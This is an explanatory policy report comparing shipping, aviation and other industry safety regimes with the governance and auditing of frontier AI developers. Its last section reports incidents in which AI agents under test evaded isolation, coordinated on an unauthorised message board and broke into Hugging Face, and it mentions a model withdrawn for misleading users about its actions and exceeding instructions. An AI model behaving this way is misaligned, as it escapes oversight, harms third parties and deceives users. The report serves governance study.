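In most of these industries, the operator pays for at least part of the checking, but it matters more whether the operator can choose the checker. A British oil company pays HSE's fees but can't switch to another regulator if HSE is strict, whereas a shipping company or an American oil company can often hire a different auditor.

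| Regime | What the authority approves | Who checks | How often | Who pays | What the operator can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping, ISM Code | The company's SMS and each ship's use of it | Flag State or recognized organization | Office every year; each ship at least once between five-yearly renewals | The company | Certificates for one ship or the whole fleet |
| US aviation, Part 5 | The airline or manufacturer, with the SMS as a condition | FAA inspectors | No fixed interval for the SMS | Mostly the government, from taxes on air travel | Its operating or production certificate |
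| EU rail | The train operator, mainly on its SMS | EU agency and national authorities | At least every five years, with supervision in between | The applicant pays for certification | Its safety certificate |
| UK offshore oil | Each installation's safety case, including the SMS | HSE, working with the environmental regulator | Case review at least every five years, with inspections in between | The operator, through fees | Permission to run the installation, or its role as operator |
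| US offshore oil | No advance approval of the SMS | Accredited audit firm, with BSEE reading the reports | Within two years, then every three | The operator | The right to operate offshore |
| US chemicals | No advance approval of the SMS | Usually the plant's own staff | Every three years | The company | No safety certificate to lose, but agencies can fine it or seek a shutdown |
| EU chemicals, Seveso III | Authorities examine an upper-tier site's safety report | National authorities | Every one or three years, or according to risk | Depends on the country | Permission to use the site |
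| US nuclear power | The reactor and the company that runs it | NRC inspectors, and INPO separately | NRC all year; INPO roughly every two years | The company, through fees and INPO dues | The reactor's licence |

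## What must AI developers already show about how they are run?

Lawmakers have required parts of a safety management system, such as a published safety plan, incident reports or an audit of one product. But no law in the European Union, California or New York makes a frontier AI developer prove, before it may operate, that its whole organisation manages safety.

The closest parallels to shipping's ISM Code are in transport. European regulators audit how car makers manage the safety of self-driving software, and the IMO has written a code that extends ISM audits to ships operated from shore.

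### Self-driving cars

An authority normally approves a type of car by testing a sample against fixed limits, and the maker may then sell every car of that type. Self-driving software is harder to approve this way because testers can't reproduce every situation it will meet on the road.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated driving systems, suggests a possible target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this target from test driving alone, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would take more than eight years to reach that total. A major software update could make the earlier hours irrelevant.

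The authority therefore looks at several kinds of evidence. It tests the car in the most relevant traffic situations, and checks whether the manufacturer's simulations are credible and whether the manufacturer has a system for reporting problems after sale. It also assesses the manufacturer's safety argument and audits its safety management system (SMS).

If a test driver reports that a car braked late for a cyclist in low sun, a track test can show whether the current software brakes in time. An auditor can also ask who received the report, whether it reached the engineers, and how the company checked that the next version fixed the problem without creating another.

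National approval authorities do this work or give it to a "technical service", a testing body that acts for them. The approval covers one type of driving system, so the audit covers how the manufacturer develops and supports that system, not the company's other activities.

It also doesn't cover whoever runs the cars. A taxi firm that buys automated vehicles counts as a "transport service operator", and the manufacturer must give the firm a manual on maintenance, weather limits and any remote staff the vehicles need. Auditing the manufacturer can't show whether the firm follows the manual. The Commission leaves the safety of local transport services to national governments.

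The EU rules cover vehicles in a defined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. A March 2026 amendment removed the limit on how many vehicles a manufacturer could get approved for automated parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

### The new United Nations rules

The United Nations forum for vehicle standards adopted worldwide rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026. Manufacturers will need audited safety management systems that cover a driving system's full life cycle, and the driving system will have to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

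In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle regulations, one of the negotiators explains that the rules rely more on the SMS, the safety case and monitoring after sale than on tests with fixed pass marks.

Regulation 185, the main text of the rules, can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because the treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object. UN News expected the rules to take effect sooner, in about a month. More than a fifth of the countries in the treaty would have to object to stop the regulation.

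The United States is not part of that treaty. It supported a parallel text for countries with other approval systems. That text also requires an SMS, but each country has to write the text into its own law. The US road safety regulator is updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the regulator is taking comments until July 2027 and lists safety management systems as a possible chapter.

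UN vehicle rules also require a certificate for the manufacturer's organisation, but it covers protection against hacking. Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer must hold a valid certificate of compliance for its cybersecurity management system before it can get a vehicle type approved. The certificate lasts up to three years. If it expires or the authority withdraws it, the authority can withdraw approval for the vehicle types that depended on it, much as a flag State withdraws ships' certificates when it withdraws the company's Document of Compliance (DOC).

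### Ships that people operate from shore

IMO adopted its code for autonomous ships in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. According to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), the code is voluntary and covers only cargo ships, including crewed ships that run some functions remotely or automatically.

The ISM Code still applies to these ships. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) also sets out what the company's safety management system should cover when people ashore or software take over work from the crew.

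Suppose Calder Shipping, the invented bulk carrier company, runs the *Alder* from a remote operations centre in Rotterdam. Calder should extend its safety management system to the centre and write down who does which task. The flag State then includes the centre in its ISM audits. The centre also needs its own certificate for every ship it operates.

If another company runs the centre, it can set up its own SMS, hold its own DOC and get a management certificate for each centre it runs. The two certified companies could then blame each other after an accident, although IMO wants the centre's certificate to set out how their systems fit together.

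Withdrawing a certificate has a less automatic effect than under the ISM Code. If the flag State withdraws the centre's certificate for the *Alder*, it should review whether the *Alder* and the centre's other ships can keep their certificates, but it does not have to withdraw them.

The *Alder* must still have a human master, who keeps overriding authority and is responsible for the ship at all times. The master can work from Rotterdam if nobody is on board, but must be on the ship if anybody is. Several masters can share a voyage, but only one can be in charge at a time, and each needs enough time to understand the ship's situation before taking over. A bad handover helped cause the Piper Alpha disaster, even though the people involved were on the same platform.

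The new code is also stricter than the ISM Code on managing change. Major software updates that could affect a system's security or stability call for another survey. If the Rotterdam centre is approved to control one ship and Calder wants to add a second, the flag State may need to reconsider the assumptions behind the first approval.

Under both codes, certificates go to ships and the companies that operate them. The firm that wrote the *Alder*'s navigation software doesn't get a certificate for its own management. The rules for cars, by contrast, put the main duty on the manufacturer.

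IMO wants to learn from early users before it makes the code binding, but in May it ran out of time to plan how and invited proposals for its December 2026 session. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) gives 2030 as the target for adopting a mandatory version, which would take effect in 2032. Several countries thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036. For comparison, the first compulsory ISM certificates came nine years after IMO's recommended management guidelines of 1989.

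### The EU AI Act's quality management system

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates many AI products according to their use. A company that sells a "high-risk" system, such as software for ranking job applicants or assessing loan applications, will need a quality management system under Article 17.

The article lists thirteen subjects that this system must cover, including design, testing, data, risk management, incident reporting, resources and the handling of changes. The company also needs an "accountability framework" that sets out what managers and other staff are responsible for. It doesn't have to name one responsible person equivalent to shipping's designated person ashore or aviation's accountable executive.

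Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires a company to have a quality management system only for its high-risk AI products. A company that sells an AI hiring tool and a video game needs the system only for the hiring tool. A frontier developer whose model runs inside another company's hiring tool generally doesn't need one, because the duty falls on the company that sells the tool under its own name.

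For most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring and credit, the company assesses itself and declares that it complies. An outside assessor, called a notified body, has a role in two main cases:

- systems that identify or categorise people from their faces or other physical traits, if the company has not fully applied official European standards;
- AI in products such as medical devices, if other EU law already requires an outside assessment.

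For the first group, the notified body examines the quality management system and the product's technical documents, then audits the company periodically. The certificate lasts up to four years. The body can suspend or withdraw it if the company stops meeting the requirements, and the company then can't rely on it to keep selling that system. The company's other products are unaffected. As in shipping, the company can usually choose its assessor.

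None of this applies yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for the listed uses. An amending law moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had not finished the standards that companies would use to show compliance.

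### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

A different part of the AI Act has applied to frontier developers since August 2025. Its strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

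The Act gives little detail on how a developer should organise this work. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is much more detailed. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act, or they can show this in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon were among the first to sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

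Under that chapter, a developer writes a framework for assessing risks and deciding which are acceptable, and reviews it at least once a year. Before releasing a model, it sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The report resembles an oil platform's safety case, except that the developer can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to accept the report.

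The code also divides responsibility inside the company:

- a board committee or similar body oversees how the company manages systemic risk;
- managers in research and product development own the risks that their work creates;
- at least one senior executive, who must not run those parts of the business, supports and monitors the work;
- internal or outside auditors tell the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

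The executive in the third group does a similar job to the designated person ashore but is more senior. Developers also promise to give safety work enough staff, money and computing power, and to promote a "healthy risk culture". They could promote that culture by surveying staff anonymously and making sure nobody suffers for raising a concern.

Of the AI rules here, this comes closest to a company-wide SMS. Its main weakness is that the code does not provide for an outside auditor to visit the company every year and compare its framework with what staff do. Outside experts usually have to evaluate a model before release, but they do not evaluate the management behind it.

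Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents and interview company representatives. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and these evaluations can include access to the source code. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

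The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It could therefore stop a company selling its main product in Europe, which for some developers would do as much damage as losing a licence. But the company could keep training new models and selling them elsewhere. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

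### California

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Each of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident. The framework must explain how the company protects its models from theft, responds to incidents and manages the risks of using its own models internally. It must also describe the "internal governance practices" that make sure staff carry out these plans.

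SB 53 doesn't require developers to name an accountable officer, but they must give staff an anonymous way to report dangers and normally have to tell officers and directors about those reports at least every three months. In the Herald of Free Enterprise case, by contrast, warnings about open doors reached some managers but were not passed further up.

The law also does not require an audit. A draft would have required an independent one every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Companies must describe how they use outside assessors, but can largely decide how much to use them.

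The most important provision is probably the one that makes a developer follow its own framework. If a company promises to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons and then skips the test, it breaks state law. British ship surveyors treat a departure from a company's own procedures in much the same way. But an AI developer can change its framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes any major change within 30 days and gives its reasons.

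Developers must report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer with these duties. California does not license these companies, so it cannot withdraw a licence as a penalty.

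Two other California bills, as introduced in 2025, would not have required developers to run a safety management system. SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models and given the developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Like SB 53, the act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Its penalties are higher, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

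New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers. The office could become important because the department already supervises banks and insurers and is used to examining how companies are run. Developers must register from November 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Registration identifies the developers to the state but does not certify that they manage safety well.

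Illinois's SB 315 requires an independent audit every year from 2028, which the California and New York laws do not. An auditor who only reads a developer's framework can say whether it covers the required subjects. To find out whether staff follow it, the auditor would have to choose a recent model, ask for its test results and talk to the people who approved its release.

### The ISO certificate for AI management

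Developers can also choose to have their management certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. It is roughly the AI counterpart of ISO 9001, the quality management standard, and applies the usual cycle of planning, checking and correcting to the risks and effects of a company's AI. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks.

Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. Amazon's cloud business had announced its own in November 2024, covering four named services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models. Amazon could therefore truthfully call itself certified even though the certificate didn't cover most of its AI work.

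The company proposes the certificate's scope, so a customer needs to read the certificate to learn which offices, products and activities it covers. A certificate for a customer-facing service may provide little evidence about the research team that trains the next model. Even a broad certificate is only evidence about management, and doesn't mean that the certifier tested a model for dangerous abilities.

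An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't prove compliance with Article 17 of the AI Act either. The standard was not designed around the Act's requirements, so European standards bodies have been writing a separate one for Article 17. As with ISO 9001, a developer that loses its certificate can keep operating.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

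These are recognisable parts of a company-wide safety regime, and the accord goes further than SB 53 on outside audits. But it is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". A company that stopped following it would not lose any permission to train or sell models.

Trump also promised to appoint someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees companies' financial reporting. He therefore knows a system in which companies hire their own auditors and a public body supervises those auditors, but no law creates such a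 body for the accord.

### The duties compared

| Rule | How much of the company it reaches | Who checks | What the company can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UN rules on automated driving (UN Regulation 185 from January 2027 at the earliest) | The manufacturer's SMS for its driving system | National approval authorities or their technical services | Approval for that type of vehicle |
| IMO's code for autonomous ships (voluntary) | The shipping company, its ships and remote centres | Flag State or recognized organization | The ship's or centre's certificate, and the DOC under the ISM Code |
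| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Management of the high-risk product | Usually the company itself, sometimes a notified body | The right to sell that product in the EU, and fines |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Management of systemic risk, up to board level for those that sign the code | The Commission's AI Office | The right to sell a model in the EU, and up to 3% of turnover |
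| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Management of catastrophic risk at the largest developers | State officials, plus independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Whatever the certificate's scope includes | A certifier that the company hires | The certificate |
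| White House accord (voluntary) | Internal controls and a board committee | An external auditor | Nothing under the accord itself |

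## What company-wide regimes have been proposed for AI developers?

Researchers and some developers have proposed regimes that go further than the laws in force. These draw mainly on financial auditing, aviation and nuclear power, and hardly at all on shipping. The earlier proposals mostly describe what a developer should set up inside the company. Later ones also cover who should check it from outside, though few would stop a developer from operating if it failed the check.

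### Three lines of defence

In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), the governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposed that AI developers organise risk management in three "lines of defence", as banks often do. The staff who run the business manage the risks of their own work, a separate risk department advises and challenges them, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the board.

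Suppose a developer called Tarn AI promises to test every new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks. The team that built the model runs the tests, and the risk department asks whether the tests were hard enough. Later, an internal auditor picks three past releases and checks whether the team finished testing each model before its release.

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Schuett argued that internal auditors could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and act as a contact for whistleblowers. The EU's code of practice has since included a similar role. But internal auditors work for the developer, so they may hesitate to report something that would delay its most important product.

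### A limit on risk, set in advance

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, objected that developers' safety policies set no clear limit on the risk the company would accept. Their own framework has four components:

- risk identification, which includes writing step-by-step scenarios of how a model could cause harm;
- risk analysis and evaluation, which starts with setting a limit, the "risk tolerance";
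- risk treatment, meaning the safeguards that keep the risk below the limit;
- risk governance, or who decides and who checks.

The developer turns its risk limit into pairs of thresholds, one for what the model can do and one for how good the safeguards must be. In a fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a test of hacking skills requires a specified level of security against theft, to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. If the developer can't reach that level, it must pause development.

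The proposal by Campos and colleagues is more precise than the ISM Code, which sets no numerical limit on risk. But they accept that current methods can't reliably connect a test score to a probability of harm. The choice of limit also matters. One of their example limits is a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A developer at that limit every year would face about a 65% chance of at least one such event in ten years. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the limit, as they do in aviation, but want developers to set their own until regulators do.

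For governance, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* assigns each risk to a senior manager. A chief risk officer challenges those managers but does not make risk decisions. Internal auditors can investigate any process and report to a board committee, and outside auditors supply expertise that the company lacks. Of these roles, the chief risk officer is most like shipping's designated person ashore (DPA), because both monitor decisions that other managers make.

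The framework also calls for outsiders to vet the developer's tests. It does not require the company to have a certificate to operate, so the developer itself would have to enforce the hold on its work.

### Safety cases for training runs

A developer can write a safety case for one AI model, much as an oil company does for one platform. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, say the debate about this idea is still new. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends safety cases for both companies' own policies and government regulation.

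Tarn might claim in its safety case that a model can't reach the internet during training, and cite repeated failed attempts to break out as evidence. The company's safety management system (SMS) would specify who writes that argument, who tries to refute it, and who has to review it when an engineer opens a new network connection. Without those arrangements, the claim could become false within days.

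OpenAI wants to use safety cases before a model is ready to deploy. In July 2026, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, says developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities make each generation of models harder to predict. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

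OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Each model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

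The company also expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This rule resembles American offshore workers' right to stop dangerous work, but goes further by making a pause the default when there is doubt.

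OpenAI's internal checks have led it to hold back at least one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had sometimes misled users about its actions and gone beyond its instructions, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. But OpenAI made that decision itself, and its leaders can approve their own safety cases, unlike those of a British oil company.

### Why auditors should look at the whole company

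*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed of these proposals for checks by outsiders. The paper has 48 authors from research institutes, universities and companies, not all of whom endorse every claim.

Auditors would verify a developer's statements about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or sabotage, and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The proposal excludes wider effects such as job losses.

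Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the whole organisation. Suppose an auditor tests Tarn's chatbot, Heron, and finds it safe. Tarn's engineers may be using a more powerful research model that the auditor never saw, with fewer safeguards and wider access to the company's computers. A week after the audit, Tarn may let Heron run computer code. Heron may also refuse a harmful request in one conversation but help with it when another program splits it into innocent-looking steps. Even if the public service is secure, thieves may be able to copy the files that make up the model and run it without safeguards.

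A company can easily leave internal models out of its safety plans. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses Californian and EU law, applies its risk process to models the company has released, but only in some cases to those it uses internally.

An auditor would therefore examine AI systems, computing hardware and governance together. Hardware records can reveal work that nobody mentioned. If Tarn can account for only 80% of its chips' running time, the auditor should ask what the other 20% was used for. For governance, the auditor would find out who approves a release, what pressures those people face and whether staff cut corners.

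### Four levels of assurance

An audit can take three weeks or several years, so Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance to show how much confidence an audit justifies. The costs below are their rough estimates. An API is the connection through which outside software uses a model.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
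| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system through an API, with its safety filters on or off, plus a few documents and interviews | Hidden systems, and differences between the documents and what staff do | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Several months | Parts of several systems, test logs, past incidents, decision records and staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
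| 3. High | Several years | All models, relevant decisions and internal messages, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception or tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections by several teams | Evasion methods that nobody yet knows | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and, as a near-term goal, level 2 for the most advanced. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to be practical by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

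A level 1 auditor relies mostly on what the company says about how it is run. If Tarn's release checklist requires a cyberattack test, the auditor can read the checklist and ask a manager about it. A level 2 auditor would repeat some of Tarn's tests, check that the model tested is the one customers use, and read the release records. The auditor would also interview staff to check whether decisions follow the written policy.

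Level 2 is therefore the first level that resembles an ISM audit, although it takes months rather than days. A Level 2 audit still relies on samples and assumes that the developer isn't actively deceiving the auditor.

The levels would also make it harder for a company to advertise a narrow audit as approval of everything it does. The audit report would have to state the audit's level and scope, and any access the company refused. Customers would need to look for this information, because the company could still call itself "independently audited" in a press release without giving these details.

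### Access, and findings that expire

Auditors at the higher levels need information that could help a competitor or a criminal. Brundage and colleagues suggest that these auditors work on monitored computers or at the developer's offices, and that only some of them see the most sensitive material. The developer shouldn't be able to watch the auditors' tests, because it could train its next model to pass them.

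Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried a setup designed to protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small systems not in commercial use. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do.

The proposal also accounts for how quickly AI companies change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as safety culture, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger another review, and software would monitor live products continuously. Every finding would list the conditions it depends on and lapse if they changed. If Tarn gave Heron the ability to run code, the finding that Heron was safe would no longer hold until an auditor had reviewed the change. A shipping company's Document of Compliance (DOC), by contrast, normally stays valid between yearly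 audits even if the company replaces most of its managers.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- lead auditors should own no shares directly in the developer;
- audit firms should keep audits strictly separate from consulting;
- people who move between audit firms and developers should wait before working on related audits;
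- contracts should follow standard, published terms, and fees should not depend on the findings.

An audit firm also shouldn't depend too heavily on one client. In other industries, the limit is often 10% or 15% of the firm's yearly fees. A firm would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%, which would be difficult if it worked only for the few frontier AI companies. The proposal accepts that AI may need a higher limit.

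Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors, but they require someone other than the developer to pay only from level 3 upwards. At the two levels they recommend now, Tarn could still choose and pay its own auditor. The Gujarat experiment with factory auditors is a good reason to change this before the industry grows.

They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. A government would approve its standards. The non-profit could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first, and could take away a bad auditor's accreditation.

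### What a developer would lose

Under this auditing proposal, a developer could correct problems before the auditor published the results. After publication, a developer with a poor result might lose customers or pay more for insurance. Governments could refuse to buy AI services from developers that hadn't passed an audit at a specified level. These pressures would have little effect on a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which has not made selling products a priority.

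Brundage and colleagues discuss compulsory audits but do not recommend a particular law. One difficulty is that existing laws give auditors few detailed standards to use, beyond requiring a company to have a policy and follow it. Tarn also has no DOC to lose, so it could fail an audit and keep training models.

OpenAI has asked for rules that would bind its competitors too. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls on behalf of the company for mandatory national safety requirements based on a model's capabilities. OpenAI later proposed a series of shared limits that no developer would pass until it had shown its safeguards were adequate. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI didn't specify the threshold or how to pass, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted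 summary.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this, the news agency ANI reported that month. Embedded evaluators could see how staff behave on ordinary days, much as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants, although a nuclear company can't remove those inspectors. The value of the AI companies' promises depends on whether the evaluators can choose what to examine, speak to staff alone and publish criticism.

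The companies have undergone some narrower outside reviews. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count this among the first level 1 audits. OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's systems. These reviews provide useful evidence about particular systems and risks, but they are not audits of how either company manages safety.

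### A standards body run by the industry

Developers could also check one another. Simpson and colleagues drew four lessons from voluntary safety bodies in aviation and four from those in nuclear power. Most of their recommendations are for groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, in which leading developers cooperate on safety, because these groups can use their members' experts and money.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since made plans for a new safety standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to form by early 2027, according to thezvi. The body could write standards and leave the checking to others, or it could send teams of experts into other companies, as INPO does at American nuclear plants. But INPO is backed by a government regulator, and the AI body would have no comparable backing.

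### Certifying models or countries

*Certified Safe* (2024) would have a regulator approve each powerful model rather than the company that develops it. The proposal draws mainly on the American system for approving aircraft designs. A developer would enter the process before training any model that uses more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one.

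Model approval gives the regulator power over a release, but approving a design doesn't show that a company will follow its own rules afterwards. Boeing delivered a 737-9 with four bolts missing, even though the design had been approved. For a company such as Tarn, model approval would work best alongside audits of how the company is run.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed certifying countries, partly on the model of IMO and its aviation counterpart, ICAO. A new international organisation would check whether each government supervised its AI developers properly. Countries in the scheme could ban imports of goods that relied on AI from an uncertified country, and stop exporting specialised chips to it.

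If Tarn's government failed the assessment, Tarn could lose foreign customers and its supply of chips, even if the company itself managed safety well. Companies would therefore have a reason to want strict supervision at home. The plan goes further than IMO, which audits its member states but cannot impose trade bans on those that do badly. The plan leaves each government to decide how to examine its developers, so each country would still need something like an ISM audit.

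### What AI proposals have taken from the ISM Code

No one seems to have published a proposal to apply the ISM Code to AI companies or to give each company a DPA. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the SOLAS convention as one of its models for shared standards, liability and tracing the causes of accidents, but warns against simply copying existing institutions. It does not discuss shipping companies' duties under SOLAS chapter IX. RAND, a research organisation, has drawn lessons for AI from seven American compliance regimes, including nuclear and chemical ones, but only about security.

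None of these sources compares the ISM Code with AI proposals element by element, so the matches below are an interpretation.

| ISM element | Nearest AI proposal | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy and objectives | A written limit on risk, from Campos and colleagues | A limit that a regulator has set |
| Defined responsibilities | A senior manager who owns each risk | Legal duties attached to those posts |
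| DPA | A chief risk officer, or OpenAI's advisory group with a board committee above it | A compulsory post with guaranteed access to top management |
| Master's overriding authority | OpenAI's rule that teams pause work if they can't clear a serious alert in 30 minutes | One named person whose decision to stop managers can't overrule |
| Qualified crew and training | No close match; the auditing proposal would accredit auditors | Required qualifications for staff who train and release models |
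| Procedures for key operations | OpenAI's safety review before each stage | Approval by someone outside the company |
| Emergency preparedness | Audits of how a company responds to incidents | Required drills, including for office staff |
| Reporting and correcting failures | Anonymous reporting, and investigation of incidents | A deadline for showing that the correction worked |
| Maintenance | Continuous monitoring of safeguards | An agreed list of safeguards whose sudden failure would be dangerous |
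| Documents | A central register of risks and safeguards | Little, except outside checks that staff use it |
| Internal audit and management review | Auditors who report to a board committee | A fixed interval, such as the Code's twelve months |
| DOC for the company | A level 2 or higher audit under Brundage and colleagues | Loss of the right to operate |
| Safety Management Certificate for each ship | A safety case for each model, or the approval in *Certified Safe* | A rule that model approvals lapse if the company loses its own certificate |
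| Recognized organizations | Accredited audit firms under an "auditor of auditors" | The oversight body itself, and an end to developers choosing their auditors |
| Flag State duties and port State control | Certified countries, with trade bans on the others | An international agreement and an organisation to run it |

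## Would a shipping-style regime work for AI developers?

No government has yet required an AI developer to hold anything like shipping's Document of Compliance (DOC), so nobody can compare results with and without one. But the AI incidents of 2026 allow a rough test, which is to ask of each failure which part of a safety management system (SMS) was missing and whether an auditor could have seen the gap in advance.

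### The warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. The models worked as agents, able to run programs and take many steps without a person approving each one. OpenAI tried to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but they got round both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

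An auditor could not have known about all the software flaws the agents used, because some were previously unknown. But OpenAI also missed warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board in late May, and saw agents reach the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to be stopped.

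On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the internal software service they were using as a message board. Engineers rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders handling the problem did not realise that the board existed or that the agents' communication mattered. The agents had a new board by 8 July and began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July.

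OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans. It monitored many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

### The misunderstanding at Anthropic

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic began searching the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 test runs and found that models had got into the real systems of three organisations in six of them. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment.

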